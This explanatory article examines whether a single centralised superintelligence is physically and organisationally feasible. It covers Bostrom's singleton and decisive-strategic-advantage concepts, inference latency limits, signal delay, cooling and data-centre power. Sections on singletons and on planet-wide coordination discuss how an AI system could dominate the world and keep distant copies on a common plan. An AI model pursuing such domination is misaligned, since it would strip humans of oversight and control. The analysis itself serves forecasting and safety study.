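# Whether a single centralised superintelligence can be built and sustained

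## What counts as a single superintelligence

A centralised superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that outperforms people at almost every intellectual task and works as one whole under one set of goals. The idea is common in writing on the long-term future of AI, usually in a story where one project pulls ahead of its rivals, its system keeps improving, and soon nobody else can resist it.

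People who argue about whether "one" superintelligence could exist often mean different things by "one", and some of their disagreement goes away once they say what they mean. The answer also depends partly on engineering and organisation. The system would take up space, use power, give off heat and break down, and its parts could not exchange signals faster than light. If it were very large, its parts could also end up working from different information or towards different goals.

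### Superintelligence and its three forms

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest". The chess program Deep Fritz does not qualify, however well it plays, because it can only play chess. Bostrom left open how a superintelligence works and whether it is conscious, so the definition covers a program on one computer and, in principle, a very large and well-organised society.

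Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. His example is a software copy of a human brain that runs at ten thousand times human speed and could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general domains. His example is MegaEarth, a planet with our communications technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion has the gifts of a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 such people alive at once. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, at least as far above us as we are above chimpanzees or dolphins.

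The word "single" becomes hard to apply to a collective superintelligence. Nobody runs MegaEarth, and Bostrom calls it loosely integrated. He suggests that as the parts of a collective work together more closely, it may eventually become a unified intellect, one large mind, but he gives no point at which this happens, and there may not be one. The essay *machine learning futures 6* (2016), a response to Bostrom's book, objects that people became individually intelligent through the need to model one another and plan together, which makes individual and collective intelligence hard to separate even in humans. If that is right, counting minds is less useful than asking how closely the parts of a system cooperate and what resources that takes.

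The forms suit different work. Speed helps most with a long series of steps that must be done in order, whereas a collective does best on tasks that can be divided. Some problems may require quality, and Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hacks could match Proust. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter that an online reading group used, makes the stronger claim that a speed superintelligence can do anything a comparable collective can do, at least as well, because the collective must divide the task and communicate among its parts. A group brings varied knowledge and approaches, but one fast system could try varied approaches in turn.

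That argument is sound, but it assumes that the fast system can be built. Bostrom notes that serial speed, the rate at which one processor works through steps in order, had stagnated by the time of the book, and that supercomputers kept improving because engineers ran more processors in parallel. The hardware industry has therefore mostly taken the collective route. But Bostrom thinks any of the three forms could in time develop the other two, so a limit on one form may only delay it.

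### Singleton and decisive strategic advantage

A superintelligence could exist without governing anything, so the question also has a political half. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over major matters such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine could each be a singleton. A government of the whole Earth would not count if there were independent space colonies within reach. Many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect one another.

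Bostrom allows a singleton to contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. If a world-spanning AI had to hand nearly all its decisions to semi-independent parts, that would count against its being one tightly unified mind, but it could still be a singleton unless the parts could also overrule the centre or escape its control.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and other areas large enough to allow complete world domination. The measure is relative. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may be a much higher bar than the power to destroy.

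An actor with a decisive advantage may not use it. Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage between 1945, when it built the atomic bomb, and 1949, when the Soviet Union followed, but it did not form a singleton. One obvious reason a state might hold back is the losses a war of conquest would bring. Another, more relevant here, is the difficulty of internal coordination. In a group of a hundred conspirators, sixty might be able to seize power and shut out the rest. Thirty-five of those sixty could then shut out the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could shut out the other fifteen. Each of the original hundred risks being shut out, and so has a reason not to start. Bostrom argues that this problem would not arise for an AI that is "a single unified agent". His argument depends heavily on that condition, which a system spread over a continent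 would not necessarily meet.

If nobody gains a decisive advantage, or nobody uses one, the result may be a *multipolar outcome*, a lasting state in which several powerful AI systems or their owners coexist and none dominates.

### Weights, training and inference

A current AI model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called its *weights*, and a procedure for the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. This arithmetic runs on *accelerators*, which are chips such as GPUs and TPUs that do many multiplications at once. A *cluster* is a group of accelerators connected by a fast network and working on one job.

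*Training* produces the weights, which usually start out random. In each step, the cluster runs a batch of examples through the model, measures the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. A *training run* repeats this step with new batches many times, often for weeks or months. Engineers measure its total computation in *FLOP*, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The cluster can split each batch across its accelerators, but every step starts with the weights from the previous step. In the standard method, the accelerators must therefore combine their corrections before any of them can continue.

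*Inference* is the use of a trained model to produce output, normally without changing its weights. A company can load the same weights onto machines in many places, and each running instance is a *copy*. The copies don't need to communicate with each other, so one can draft a contract in Oregon while another checks software in Finland. Most language models still have to write each answer in sequence, because each piece of text depends on the ones before it.

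How far apart the machines can be depends on two properties of the links between them. *Latency* is the delay between sending a signal and its arrival, and *bandwidth* is the amount of data a link can carry per second. Sending a model with a trillion two-byte weights over an Atlantic link of 100 gigabits per second takes 160 seconds, although the first bit arrives after a few hundredths of a second. Ten such links in parallel would cut the 160 seconds to 16, but the first bit would take just as long to arrive because that delay is set by distance.

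### One site, one model, one agency

A company might serve one model to its customers from twenty data centres on four continents. This system has *unity of model* because all twenty data centres hold identical weights. It lacks *unity of site*, which would mean one physical machine in one place. It also lacks *unity of agency*, meaning one set of goals and decisions that binds every part, because each copy works for whichever customer is using it. Two copies may negotiate with each other over the price of a lorry, one for the buyer and one for the seller, without access to each other's information.

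The company can then give the system unity of agency, without moving any machines or changing any weights, by giving every copy the same objective and requiring them all to follow one planner's decisions. Other combinations are just as easy to construct.

| System | One site | One model | One agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, served to many customers from twenty data centres | no | yes | no |
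| The same copies under one planner that binds them all | no | yes | yes |
| One data centre that rents machines to rival firms, each with its own model | yes | no | no |
| A government that runs several different models under one command | no | no | yes |

A superintelligence would need a yes in every column to be centralised in the strictest sense, but only a yes in the last to dominate the world. Bostrom writes in an endnote that a software mind might run on one machine or on a worldwide network, and that the concentration his book discusses is concentration of power. That framing is reasonable for a book on strategy, but it doesn't explain how a network of machines comes to act as one agent and how it stays that way.

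Bostrom's list of the advantages of digital minds contains part of an answer. A "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid the quarrels that slow human organisations down. The copies could also share memories: a billion of them might synchronise their databases periodically, so that each knew whatever any of them had learned in the previous hour. Both are real advantages over people, but identical weights aren't enough to provide either. Bostrom includes the common goal in his definition of the clan, and the copies in the lorry example have identical weights but no common goal. Hourly synchronisation needs bandwidth in proportion to what a billion copies have learned, and the copies would act on different information for up to an hour at a time.

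### Building one and sustaining one

A project might build a superintelligence in a single training run of a few months, but keeping it in charge of anything takes work that continues indefinitely. Somebody or something has to supply electricity, replace chips as they fail, protect the weights from theft and sabotage, keep the copies working towards the same ends, and prevent rivals from catching up. A project could fail at any of these tasks even after building the superintelligence.

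Writers on the subject tend to say more about building a single superintelligence than about sustaining one. Bostrom thinks that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies develop in a way that lets it suppress internal challengers. According to the EA Forum entry, domination may require safety from future attacks as well as existing ones. On that reading, a lead that disappears after four years was never a decisive advantage.

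In the 2014 book Bostrom also describes a "wise-singleton sustainability threshold", the level of capability above which a patient singleton, alert to threats to its survival, could settle much of the accessible universe. The threshold is low. Bostrom thinks humanity is already past it in technology and intellect, and lacks only coordination and wisdom. This may well be correct, but it gives little help in judging whether a single superintelligence can be sustained, because Bostrom assumes a singleton that is already well coordinated internally and faces no intelligent opposition. Those two conditions are the hardest to secure for an AI system spread over many sites in a world with rivals.

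### Amdahl's law

If a superintelligence has to run on many machines, it matters how much each extra machine adds. The standard starting point is a formula named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who set out the argument behind it in 1967. Suppose a job takes one hour on one machine. A share *s* of the work is serial, meaning that its steps must happen in order, and the remaining share, 1 − *s*, divides perfectly among *N* machines. The serial part still takes *s* hours and the rest takes (1 − *s*)/*N*, so

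speedup = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*).

As *N* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/*s*. If 1% of the work is serial, no number of machines gives more than a hundredfold speedup.

| Machines | 10% serial | 1% serial | 0.1% serial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 91 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 99 | 909 |
| No limit | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

If 1% of the work is serial, going from a thousand machines to ten thousand raises the speedup from 91 times to 99 times, an increase of less than 10%.

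Amdahl's law applies to one job of fixed size. A million unrelated questions from a million customers involve almost no serial work, so twenty data centres can answer nearly twenty times as many as one. Owners of large machines also tend to take on larger jobs, in which the serial part is often a smaller share. The computer scientist John Gustafson made this point in 1988 against pessimistic readings of Amdahl. The law therefore doesn't limit how much a collective can do in total, but it does limit how soon the collective can finish one particular piece of reasoning, which may decide a contest with a rival.

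Nobody knows how much of hard thinking has to be done in sequence. Bostrom observes that many of the most useful algorithms are difficult to run in parallel, which suggests that much of it does. The human brain is some evidence against this. Its neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything it does in under a second takes little more than a hundred sequential steps, and that is enough to recognise a face or follow a sentence. Proving a theorem or making a military plan may take many more.

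Human science gives a rough test of what more minds achieve. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, a commenter, PhilGoetz, reported that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the scientific community's inability to absorb what it produces. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. One of them, who did experiments on graphene, said each publishable experiment had to be far more complicated than the one before. Both explanations fit the decline, so it doesn't show how much of the loss comes from coordination.

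Amdahl's formula omits coordination, because it assumes that exchanging results between machines takes no time. In a real cluster, the time this takes tends to increase with the number of machines and, once they no longer fit in one building, with the distance between them, so past some size an extra machine can make the job slower.

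## Signal delay and the size of a unified mind

No signal travels faster than light, so each part of a large machine acts on slightly old information about the other parts. How much this matters depends on how much a part can do while it waits. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, expressed the relation as a ratio:

*S* = length / (signal speed × cycle time)

The length is the size of the system, and the cycle time is the time one part takes to complete a basic step. *S* is therefore the number of steps a part completes while a signal crosses the system. When *S* is well below 1, every part can receive signals from all the others before its next step, but when *S* is a million, a part completes a million steps before a signal from the far side reaches it.

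Sandberg puts *S* at about 1 for the human brain, which is roughly 0.1 metres long, with signals that travel at about 100 metres per second and a neuron cycle of about a millisecond. For a 1999 microprocessor, *S* was between 0.001 and 0.01. He gives about 3 for the internet, based on a length of 1,000 kilometres and signals close to the speed of light. He doesn't state the cycle time, but his figure implies about a millisecond, which is suitable for a human user. The processors at either end have nanosecond cycles, which put *S* above three million, so the network is effectively far larger for them than for its users.

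The human mind as a whole acts over hundreds of milliseconds, and light travels 30,000 kilometres in a tenth of a second. Sandberg concludes that a software mind running at human speed could extend about 30,000 kilometres before signal delays slowed it down. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, which reduces the figure to 20,000 kilometres, roughly the distance along the Earth's surface between opposite points. Signal delay therefore would not prevent a planet-wide mind from thinking as fast as a person.

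Faster minds have to be smaller. A later essay, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, puts the maximum radius of a spherical computer whose parts stay in step at *tc*/2, where *t* is the cycle time and *c* the speed of light, or half that if each request needs a reply. A computer the size of the Earth could manage about 25 cycles a second, while one with nanosecond cycles could be only centimetres across. Groups of minds face the same limit, since each tenfold gain in speed cuts the usable radius to a tenth and the usable area to a hundredth. According to *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, a community of minds sped up 100,000 times could have 2.8 billion members, but one sped up 10 million times could have only 280,000.

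### How fast one language model can run

A language model writes in *tokens*, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. At 1,000 tokens a second, each token takes a millisecond, in which light in fibre travels 200 kilometres. But producing a token takes many steps, because a model's weights form a stack of layers and each layer needs the output of the one below. If each step takes 10 microseconds, light can travel 2 kilometres per step, though a real model may allow less. Meta's Llama 3 70B, with 70 billion weights, has 80 layers, each with four multiplications that must happen in order. At 1,000 tokens a second, each of those 320 steps can take about 3 microseconds, in which light travels about 600 metres through fibre.

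These distances are upper limits, and at present other delays are much larger than the travel time of light. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, puts the time for a message between neighbouring chips at about one microsecond. Light crosses the metre or two between them in about a hundredth of that time. Nearly all of the delay comes from electronics and software, so engineers can still reduce it.

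They need many chips in the first place because of memory. To write one token, an ordinary model has to read all its weights. Llama 3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and NVIDIA's H100 accelerator reads 3.3 terabytes a second. A single H100 would need 42 milliseconds per token even if it could hold the whole model, which it can't. Dividing the weights among chips divides the reading time, but the chips must then combine their partial results after each multiplication. Erdil's simplest formula for the time per token adds the two:

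time per token = *L* × *r* × 2*h*(√*N* − 1) + *W*/(*N* × *B*)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *r* the number of exchanges per layer, *h* the delay of one hop between chips, *N* the number of chips, *W* the size of the weights and *B* each chip's memory bandwidth. The square root appears because the best way to divide a large grid of weights is to cut it both lengthwise and crosswise, so that only about √*N* chips take part in each exchange. The first term is the coordination cost that Amdahl's formula leaves out. For Llama 3 70B on H100s, with four exchanges per layer and one-microsecond hops, the formula gives:

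| Chips | Exchanging results (ms) | Reading weights (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 10.6 | 89 |
| 26 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 235 |
| 100 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 162 |
| 260 | 9.7 | 0.2 | 102 |

Past 26 chips, adding more makes the model slower, regardless of budget. A better network layout would reduce the slowdown shown at the bottom of the table, but there would still be an optimal number of chips.

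*Speculative decoding* partly avoids the need to generate tokens one after another. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. If each draft token has an 80% chance of acceptance, a pass yields at most five tokens on average. Erdil estimates that, at a given cost, the technique makes Llama 3 70B about 66% faster and doubles the speed of the 405-billion-weight version.

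The speed ceiling depends mostly on how long chips take to exchange data. In a more detailed model, with delays taken from NVIDIA's communication software, Erdil gets at most 122 tokens a second for the 405-billion-weight Llama, even with speculative decoding. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a limit study by NVIDIA researchers, reports 743 for the same model without speculative decoding. The study assumes that more than 16 chips can complete an exchange in 1.5 microseconds, and it leaves out software overheads. It also never divides a layer among more than 128 chips, because larger exchanges take too long. Even under these favourable assumptions, going from 8 chips to 128 raises the speed only about ninefold.

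By the same study's estimate, faster memory would let large models generate 1,500 to 2,800 tokens a second, but only if exchanges still take about a microsecond. Reaching 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter texts or new algorithms. These estimates cover one family of designs, and a new architecture with fewer serial steps could exceed them. Even at 2,000 tokens a second, a model would produce text several hundred times faster than a person speaks.

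### What size costs

Larger models take longer to produce each token, but the time grows more slowly than model size. The number of layers has tended to grow as roughly the fourth root of the number of weights. On that assumption, Erdil's formula implies that the shortest possible time per token grows as the square root of model size. Measurements of Google's PaLM models fit this well. The fastest times were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for models of 8, 62 and 540 billion weights.

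A model with 70 trillion weights, a thousand times as many as Llama 3 70B, would need about 1,750 H100s just to store them. Extending the formula far beyond the models that Erdil tested gives a rough estimate that it would write around six tokens a second, which is still faster than most people talk. If larger models have more insight, a slow and very large model might be worth having for the most important questions.

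*Mixture-of-experts* models weaken the link between size and speed because they use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3 is such a model, with 671 billion weights, and Erdil's ceiling for it is 215 tokens a second, well above the ceiling for the smaller Llama. But the design also adds delay. *FLINT* (2026), which proposes giving accelerators much larger flash memories, examines models that are spread over many chips only because they would not otherwise fit. Most of the synchronisation delay in these models comes from uneven demand for the experts, which leaves some chips waiting for others. Larger memories would reduce the need to spread the models out.

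A model can run across several sites if its owner accepts a lower speed, but how far apart the sites can be depends heavily on where engineers split the model. Suppose the first half of the layers is at one site and the second half is at another, 1,000 kilometres away. Each token requires a round trip between them, which takes 10 milliseconds, so the model can write at most 100 tokens a second. With the sites on opposite sides of the Earth, the maximum is five tokens a second. If engineers instead divided every layer between those two distant sites, the 320 exchanges in a model like Llama 3 70B would take at least 32 seconds per token.

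### Why one model runs as many copies

These limits may seem to imply that there will always be many powerful AIs rather than just one. The argument is that hardware sets a maximum size for a model, and a cluster that can train a model of that size can run thousands of copies of it at once.

Limited memory bandwidth is a reason to run many copies of a model at once. Davies and colleagues find that when a chip serves very few users, its main arithmetic units do at most 1% of the work they could, because they spend nearly all their time waiting for the model's weights to arrive from memory. Once a weight has arrived, the chip can apply it to many conversations in little extra time. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* puts the imbalance between arithmetic and memory at about 1,000 to 1, so an efficient service needs around a thousand simultaneous users. Someone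 who ran a large model alone might pay a thousand times as much as a customer of a shared service. The corresponding formula in Erdil gives about 300 simultaneous requests for an H100 with two-byte weights. Either way, the owner of a cluster has a strong reason to run hundreds of lines of thought at once, and so would a superintelligence that owned its own cluster.

The claim about maximum size is weaker, because the formulas contain no size at which a model stops working. Today's chips impose practical limits, and someone who wants fast answers will stop well short of the largest model that could run, but both memory per chip and the speed of exchanges can improve.

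The conclusion doesn't follow in any case, because a thousand copies of one model can still act as a single agent. The number of rival models depends on how many organisations can afford to build one. Memory bandwidth is still a reason to doubt that a superintelligence could be a single stream of thought that makes full use of a giant computer, since most of the machine would stand idle.

### Zeus, a planet-sized computer

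Far larger machines are limited by space as well as time, because the links between distant parts take up room. Sandberg illustrates this with an imaginary computer called Zeus, a sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Its processing nodes switch in about a picosecond, a trillionth of a second. He makes each node 0.3 millimetres across, the distance light travels in that time, to keep *S* at 1 within it.

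Each node has about 100 links, nearly all of them to its neighbours. The 1% that go to distant parts of the sphere are light channels about a tenth of a micrometre wide. Even so, these long links take up some 2,200 times the volume of the nodes, so more than 99.9% of Zeus is wiring. Sandberg therefore places the nodes in a layer 1,350 metres thick at the surface, like the cortex of a brain, and fills the interior with links.

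A signal between two distant nodes in the sphere takes a few hundredths of a second, and each node can switch about 40 billion times in that period (*S* = 4 × 10¹⁰). Zeus is therefore far less tightly connected than a brain, despite all its wiring.

The wiring problem gets worse as a machine grows. If every node keeps the same number of long links, the total volume of the links grows as the fourth power of the machine's radius, while the volume of the nodes grows only as the cube. Under the same assumptions, the long links in a machine one kilometre across would take up about an eighth as much space as the nodes. Zeus is therefore poor evidence against a superintelligence in a large data centre. The obvious remedy for much bigger machines is to give each node fewer long links, but distant parts then exchange less information.

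### Fast parts and a slow centre

The main reply to all these limits is that a mind doesn't need to work at one speed. Sandberg points to people, who react quickly although the brain as a whole is slow. Low-level systems handle most perception and movement by themselves, and slower high-level systems step in when needed. He suggests that a mind with more levels could be much larger and still stay unified at the top. The high levels would be slow, but most of the work would happen below them. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* describes a similar arrangement for machines, with subsystems that are synchronised internally and exchange messages on a slower timescale.

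Biology gives some support to the idea that a narrow, slow centre can direct a very capable creature. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, signals take over 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. The elephant relies less on reflexes and moves more slowly, but it is still one animal and is more intelligent than the bee. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human senses take in about a billion bits a second, while human behaviour as a whole expresses only about 10. They suggest that an "outer" brain handles the fast stream of sensation and movement, and an "inner" brain works with the few bits needed to choose what to do.

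None of these brains has an *S* anywhere near that of Zeus, though, so they show only that a hierarchy works when delays are moderate. Sandberg also cites people who still experience themselves as one person after surgeons have disconnected their brain hemispheres. But a system may regard itself as unified when its actions are not. In laboratory tests, the two hemispheres of such patients can respond to different information, and sometimes the hands work against each other.

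In a hierarchy of language models, many fast copies would do the detailed work and send reports to a larger, slower planner. The planner could read a report much faster than it could write one, because a model can process the tokens of an existing text in parallel. Working memory would be a greater constraint. For the 405-billion-weight Llama, Davies and colleagues calculate that a text of 64,000 tokens takes up almost 16 gigabytes beyond the weights. At that rate, a million tokens of reports would need about 250 gigabytes, and the planner would have to read all 250 gigabytes again for each token it wrote. The copies would therefore have to summarise heavily, and the planner would lack any details they left out.

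*The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) extends the same reasoning to astronomical scale. It reports on a meeting of about 25 people at MIT who considered minds made of swarms of orbiting machines, powered by a star or by matter falling into a giant black hole. Signal delays would be about ten minutes around a star like the Sun and days to years around the black hole. The report suggests that delay may matter more than total power in determining whether such a swarm is one intelligence or a loose federation.

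The workshop report proposes a design with fast controllers for local work, coordinators for each ring of the swarm and, if the mind needs to be coherent, a global synchroniser. The machines would do as much as possible locally and combine results rarely, and the slow layers would shape the goals of the fast ones. The report suggests there may be no maximum size for a coherent mind, provided its organisation can adapt to growing delays. That condition is demanding, and the proposal is informed speculation with no working system behind it. The report also warns that specialised parts that run for long periods without outside input are a poor choice for anyone who wants a single coherent mind, yet the design relies on those periods to tolerate the delays.

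Whether a spread-out hierarchy could have a single conscious experience is a separate question, and the answer depends on whether all the parts of an experience must be present at the same moment. If they must, many distributed systems would fail the test, and so might a model in a single rack, because its layers work one after another. If each part only has to occur at some point within a short period, the test is so easy to pass that very unlikely candidates might count as conscious. A superintelligence could be dangerous or useful in either case, because even an unconscious system can carry out a single plan.

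Control depends mainly on how much a part can do before the centre can respond. The table gives the round-trip signal time at several distances, the number of tokens a model writes in that time at 1,000 a second, and how long the wait would seem to a mind running ten thousand times faster than a human one, which is Bostrom's example. The last row uses Sandberg's calculation of the average distance between nodes in a swarm as wide as the Earth's orbit.

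| Distance | Round trip | Tokens written meanwhile | Wait at 10,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km of fibre | 20 microseconds | less than one | 0.2 seconds |
| 1,000 km of fibre | 10 milliseconds | 10 | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 20,000 km of fibre | 0.2 seconds | 200 | 33 minutes |
| 660 light-seconds | 22 minutes | 1.3 million | 5 months |

On Earth these waits are manageable. A model on the far side of the planet can write a long paragraph before a reply arrives, and to a sped-up mind the wait would feel about as long as an office worker's wait for an email. Human organisations stay under central direction despite much longer delays. A planet-wide system could not respond as a whole to an event that was over in a tenth of a second, such as a burst of automated trading, so the nearest part would have to respond alone. A rival housed in one building would have the advantage in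 such events. But most contests for power last for days or years, which is ample time for a planet-wide system to act on a common plan.

Signal delay limits how quickly a system can respond as a whole, but not how large it can be. Parts on opposite sides of the Earth can pursue the same goal as easily as parts in the same rack. The centre cannot approve every move of a distant part, so it has to give the part goals and standing instructions in advance. The longer the delay, the more the centre depends on the part to follow them.

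## Power supply and waste heat

Making a computer compact shortens the delays between its parts, but nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat, and a compact machine has little surface through which to lose it. Heat is therefore a reason to spread out the parts of a large computer.

### The Landauer limit

Some of this heat is unavoidable in ordinary computing. When a computer erases a bit, for example by setting a memory cell to zero whatever it held before, two possible states become one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total disorder to fall, so the machine must release at least a minimum amount of heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer derived this minimum in 1961:

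energy per erased bit = *k* × *T* × ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature (300 K) the limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Present chips use far more energy than the Landauer limit, the theoretical minimum for erasing a bit of information. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) puts the energy of a single switching event at about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, a few thousand times the limit. The gap is wider for whole arithmetic operations, which take many switching events. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that chips perform about 10¹³ FLOP per joule. An ideal chip working with 8-bit numbers would erase about 10 bits per operation and could therefore perform about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. By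 this estimate, today's chips use about three million times the minimum energy.

A computer that never erased anything could go below the limit, though no large computer works this way yet. Sandberg notes that any computation can be done reversibly with modestly more time and memory. But a reversible computer would still have to erase bits to correct its errors, and it couldn't reversibly clear unpredictable data it had taken in from the outside world.

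A machine at the Landauer limit could still overheat if it were dense and fast enough. Sandberg considers a molecular computer with 10¹² bits per cubic centimetre, each switching 10¹⁵ times a second. It would give off 2.8 megawatts per cubic centimetre and vaporise.

### How large a passively cooled computer can be

Suppose a solid sphere of radius *r* produces *P* watts in each cubic metre and loses heat only by radiation from its surface. It produces (4/3)π*r*³*P* watts, and at surface temperature *T* it can radiate at most 4π*r*²σ*T*⁴ watts, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Heat production grows with the cube of the radius but heat loss only with the square, so the two are equal at a maximum radius:

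*r* = 3σ*T*⁴ / *P*

At the power density of a current AI rack, this radius is only a few centimetres. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for AI training, gives the power of NVIDIA's NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators, as 120 kilowatts. The rack takes up about 1.5 cubic metres, so *P* is about 80,000 watts per cubic metre. With a surface at 85 °C (358 K), the maximum radius is 3.5 centimetres. In a room at 300 K, the walls would radiate about half as much heat back, which reduces the radius to less than 2 centimetres. At 1,000 K, which Sandberg takes as a rough ceiling for machines made of ordinary molecules, the maximum radius would still be only 2.1 metres.

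Engineers avoid the limit by piping the heat to outdoor coolers with a larger surface. Racks using a gigawatt would fit inside a ball with a radius of 14 metres, but at 85 °C a ball would need a radius of about 290 metres to radiate that much heat. For the same rise in temperature, a litre of water carries about 3,500 times as much heat as a litre of air. If the coolant warms by 10 °C, an NVL72 rack needs about 3 litres of water or 10 cubic metres of air per second.

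Liquid cooling has a size limit too, because the coolant must enter and leave through the surface. In a solid ball of such racks with water flowing at 2 metres a second, the pipes would fill the whole cross-section at a radius of roughly 400 metres. A ball that size would use about 20,000 gigawatts, close to humanity's total energy use, so this limit doesn't affect any machine that people are likely to build on Earth.

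A flat layout also makes cooling easier. Sandberg points out that a sphere is the worst possible shape for losing heat. In a single-storey building, the roof area grows in proportion to the number of racks, so cooling sets no maximum size, though the links get longer. The roughly 8,300 racks in a gigawatt site, at 5 square metres of floor each, would fit in a square about 200 metres wide. Light in fibre crosses that distance in a microsecond, about as long as one hop between neighbouring chips. Real campuses cover far more land, but spreading out a machine of this size to cool it adds only microseconds of delay.

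The conflict between heat and delay becomes severe only at astronomical sizes. Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, but a cold surface radiates so little heat that it has to be enormous. Sandberg calculates that a shell around the Sun could erase the most bits per second at a radius of 629 light-hours. A signal would take more than seven weeks to cross it.

### The largest sites

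Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the largest AI data centres in November 2026 by IT power, the electrical capacity of their computing hardware. Epoch, a research institute that tracks AI, estimates this capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements.

| Site | Operating (MW) | Planned (MW) | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 1,925 | 2028 |
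| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,531 | 2027 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | below 1,531 | – |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | below 824 | 2,263 | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | below 824 | 1,750 | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | below 824 | 1,632 | 2028 |

The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20% to 40% to the power that a site's IT equipment uses.

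Epoch's estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so New Carlisle could plausibly have anywhere from 740 to 1,450 megawatts. This makes the order of the top three sites uncertain. The estimates also measure capacity, and a site may use less than that or divide its chips among many jobs, so they don't show that anyone has run a single computation on a gigawatt.

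According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at one site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, and the largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years. At that rate, the record would grow from its November 2026 level to about 3.6 gigawatts by the second quarter of 2028, when Fairwater Wisconsin is due to be finished. Fairwater, planned at 2.3 gigawatts, is the largest project on Epoch's list, so growth may be about to slow. But Epoch lists only projects that have broken ground, and a larger one could still start and finish by that date.

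### Getting a gigawatt from the grid

A developer needs the local utility's agreement before connecting a load of this size. The utility studies whether its lines and power stations can handle the load, and it may first have to build new lines and substations, which can take longer than building the data centre. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), an analysis of the continental United States, concludes that how soon a site can get power is the dominant factor in its energy costs. This is plausible because a year of electricity at one gigawatt costs about $530 million at $60 a megawatt-hour, whereas the chips cost tens of billions of dollars and lose value while they sit without power.

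Developers therefore pay for faster ways to get power, such as generating their own electricity. Elon Musk's company xAI, for instance, started its first Colossus site in 2024 with gas turbines on the premises, before the grid could supply all the power it wanted. Developers can also split one training run among several sites, each with its own grid connection.

On-site generation avoids the queue for a grid connection, but the site then needs fuel and spare generators. If it has no grid connection at all, its few generators must match every change in its demand, whereas a large grid spreads each change over hundreds of generators.

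### Power swings in training

A training cluster's power demand can change very quickly because its accelerators all pause together between steps. *EasyRider* reports that an H100's power falls by about 80% within milliseconds when it pauses. If a whole gigawatt cluster did the same, its demand would fall and rise again every few seconds by as much as San Diego's average demand.

*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) analyses a smaller cluster of 100,000 H100 chips. Each chip draws about 700 watts when computing and 100 when idle. Including losses in the power supply, its demand on the grid swings by 667 watts, so if all the chips run in step, total demand swings by 66.7 megawatts. Training steps of one to ten seconds repeat this swing at 0.1 to 1 hertz. Generators in distant parts of a large grid naturally oscillate against each other at about the same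 frequencies, and swings in demand at a matching frequency can amplify those oscillations.

Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, describe power swings at about 0.4 hertz that the Virginia utility Dominion first mistook for a stability problem in its grid. A year of measurements showed that they came from the duty cycle of computing work. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes faster ripples of 5 to 30 hertz on top of the slow cycle. E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid* reports that dozens of scientists from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI warned in 2025 that such swings could physically damage grid equipment.

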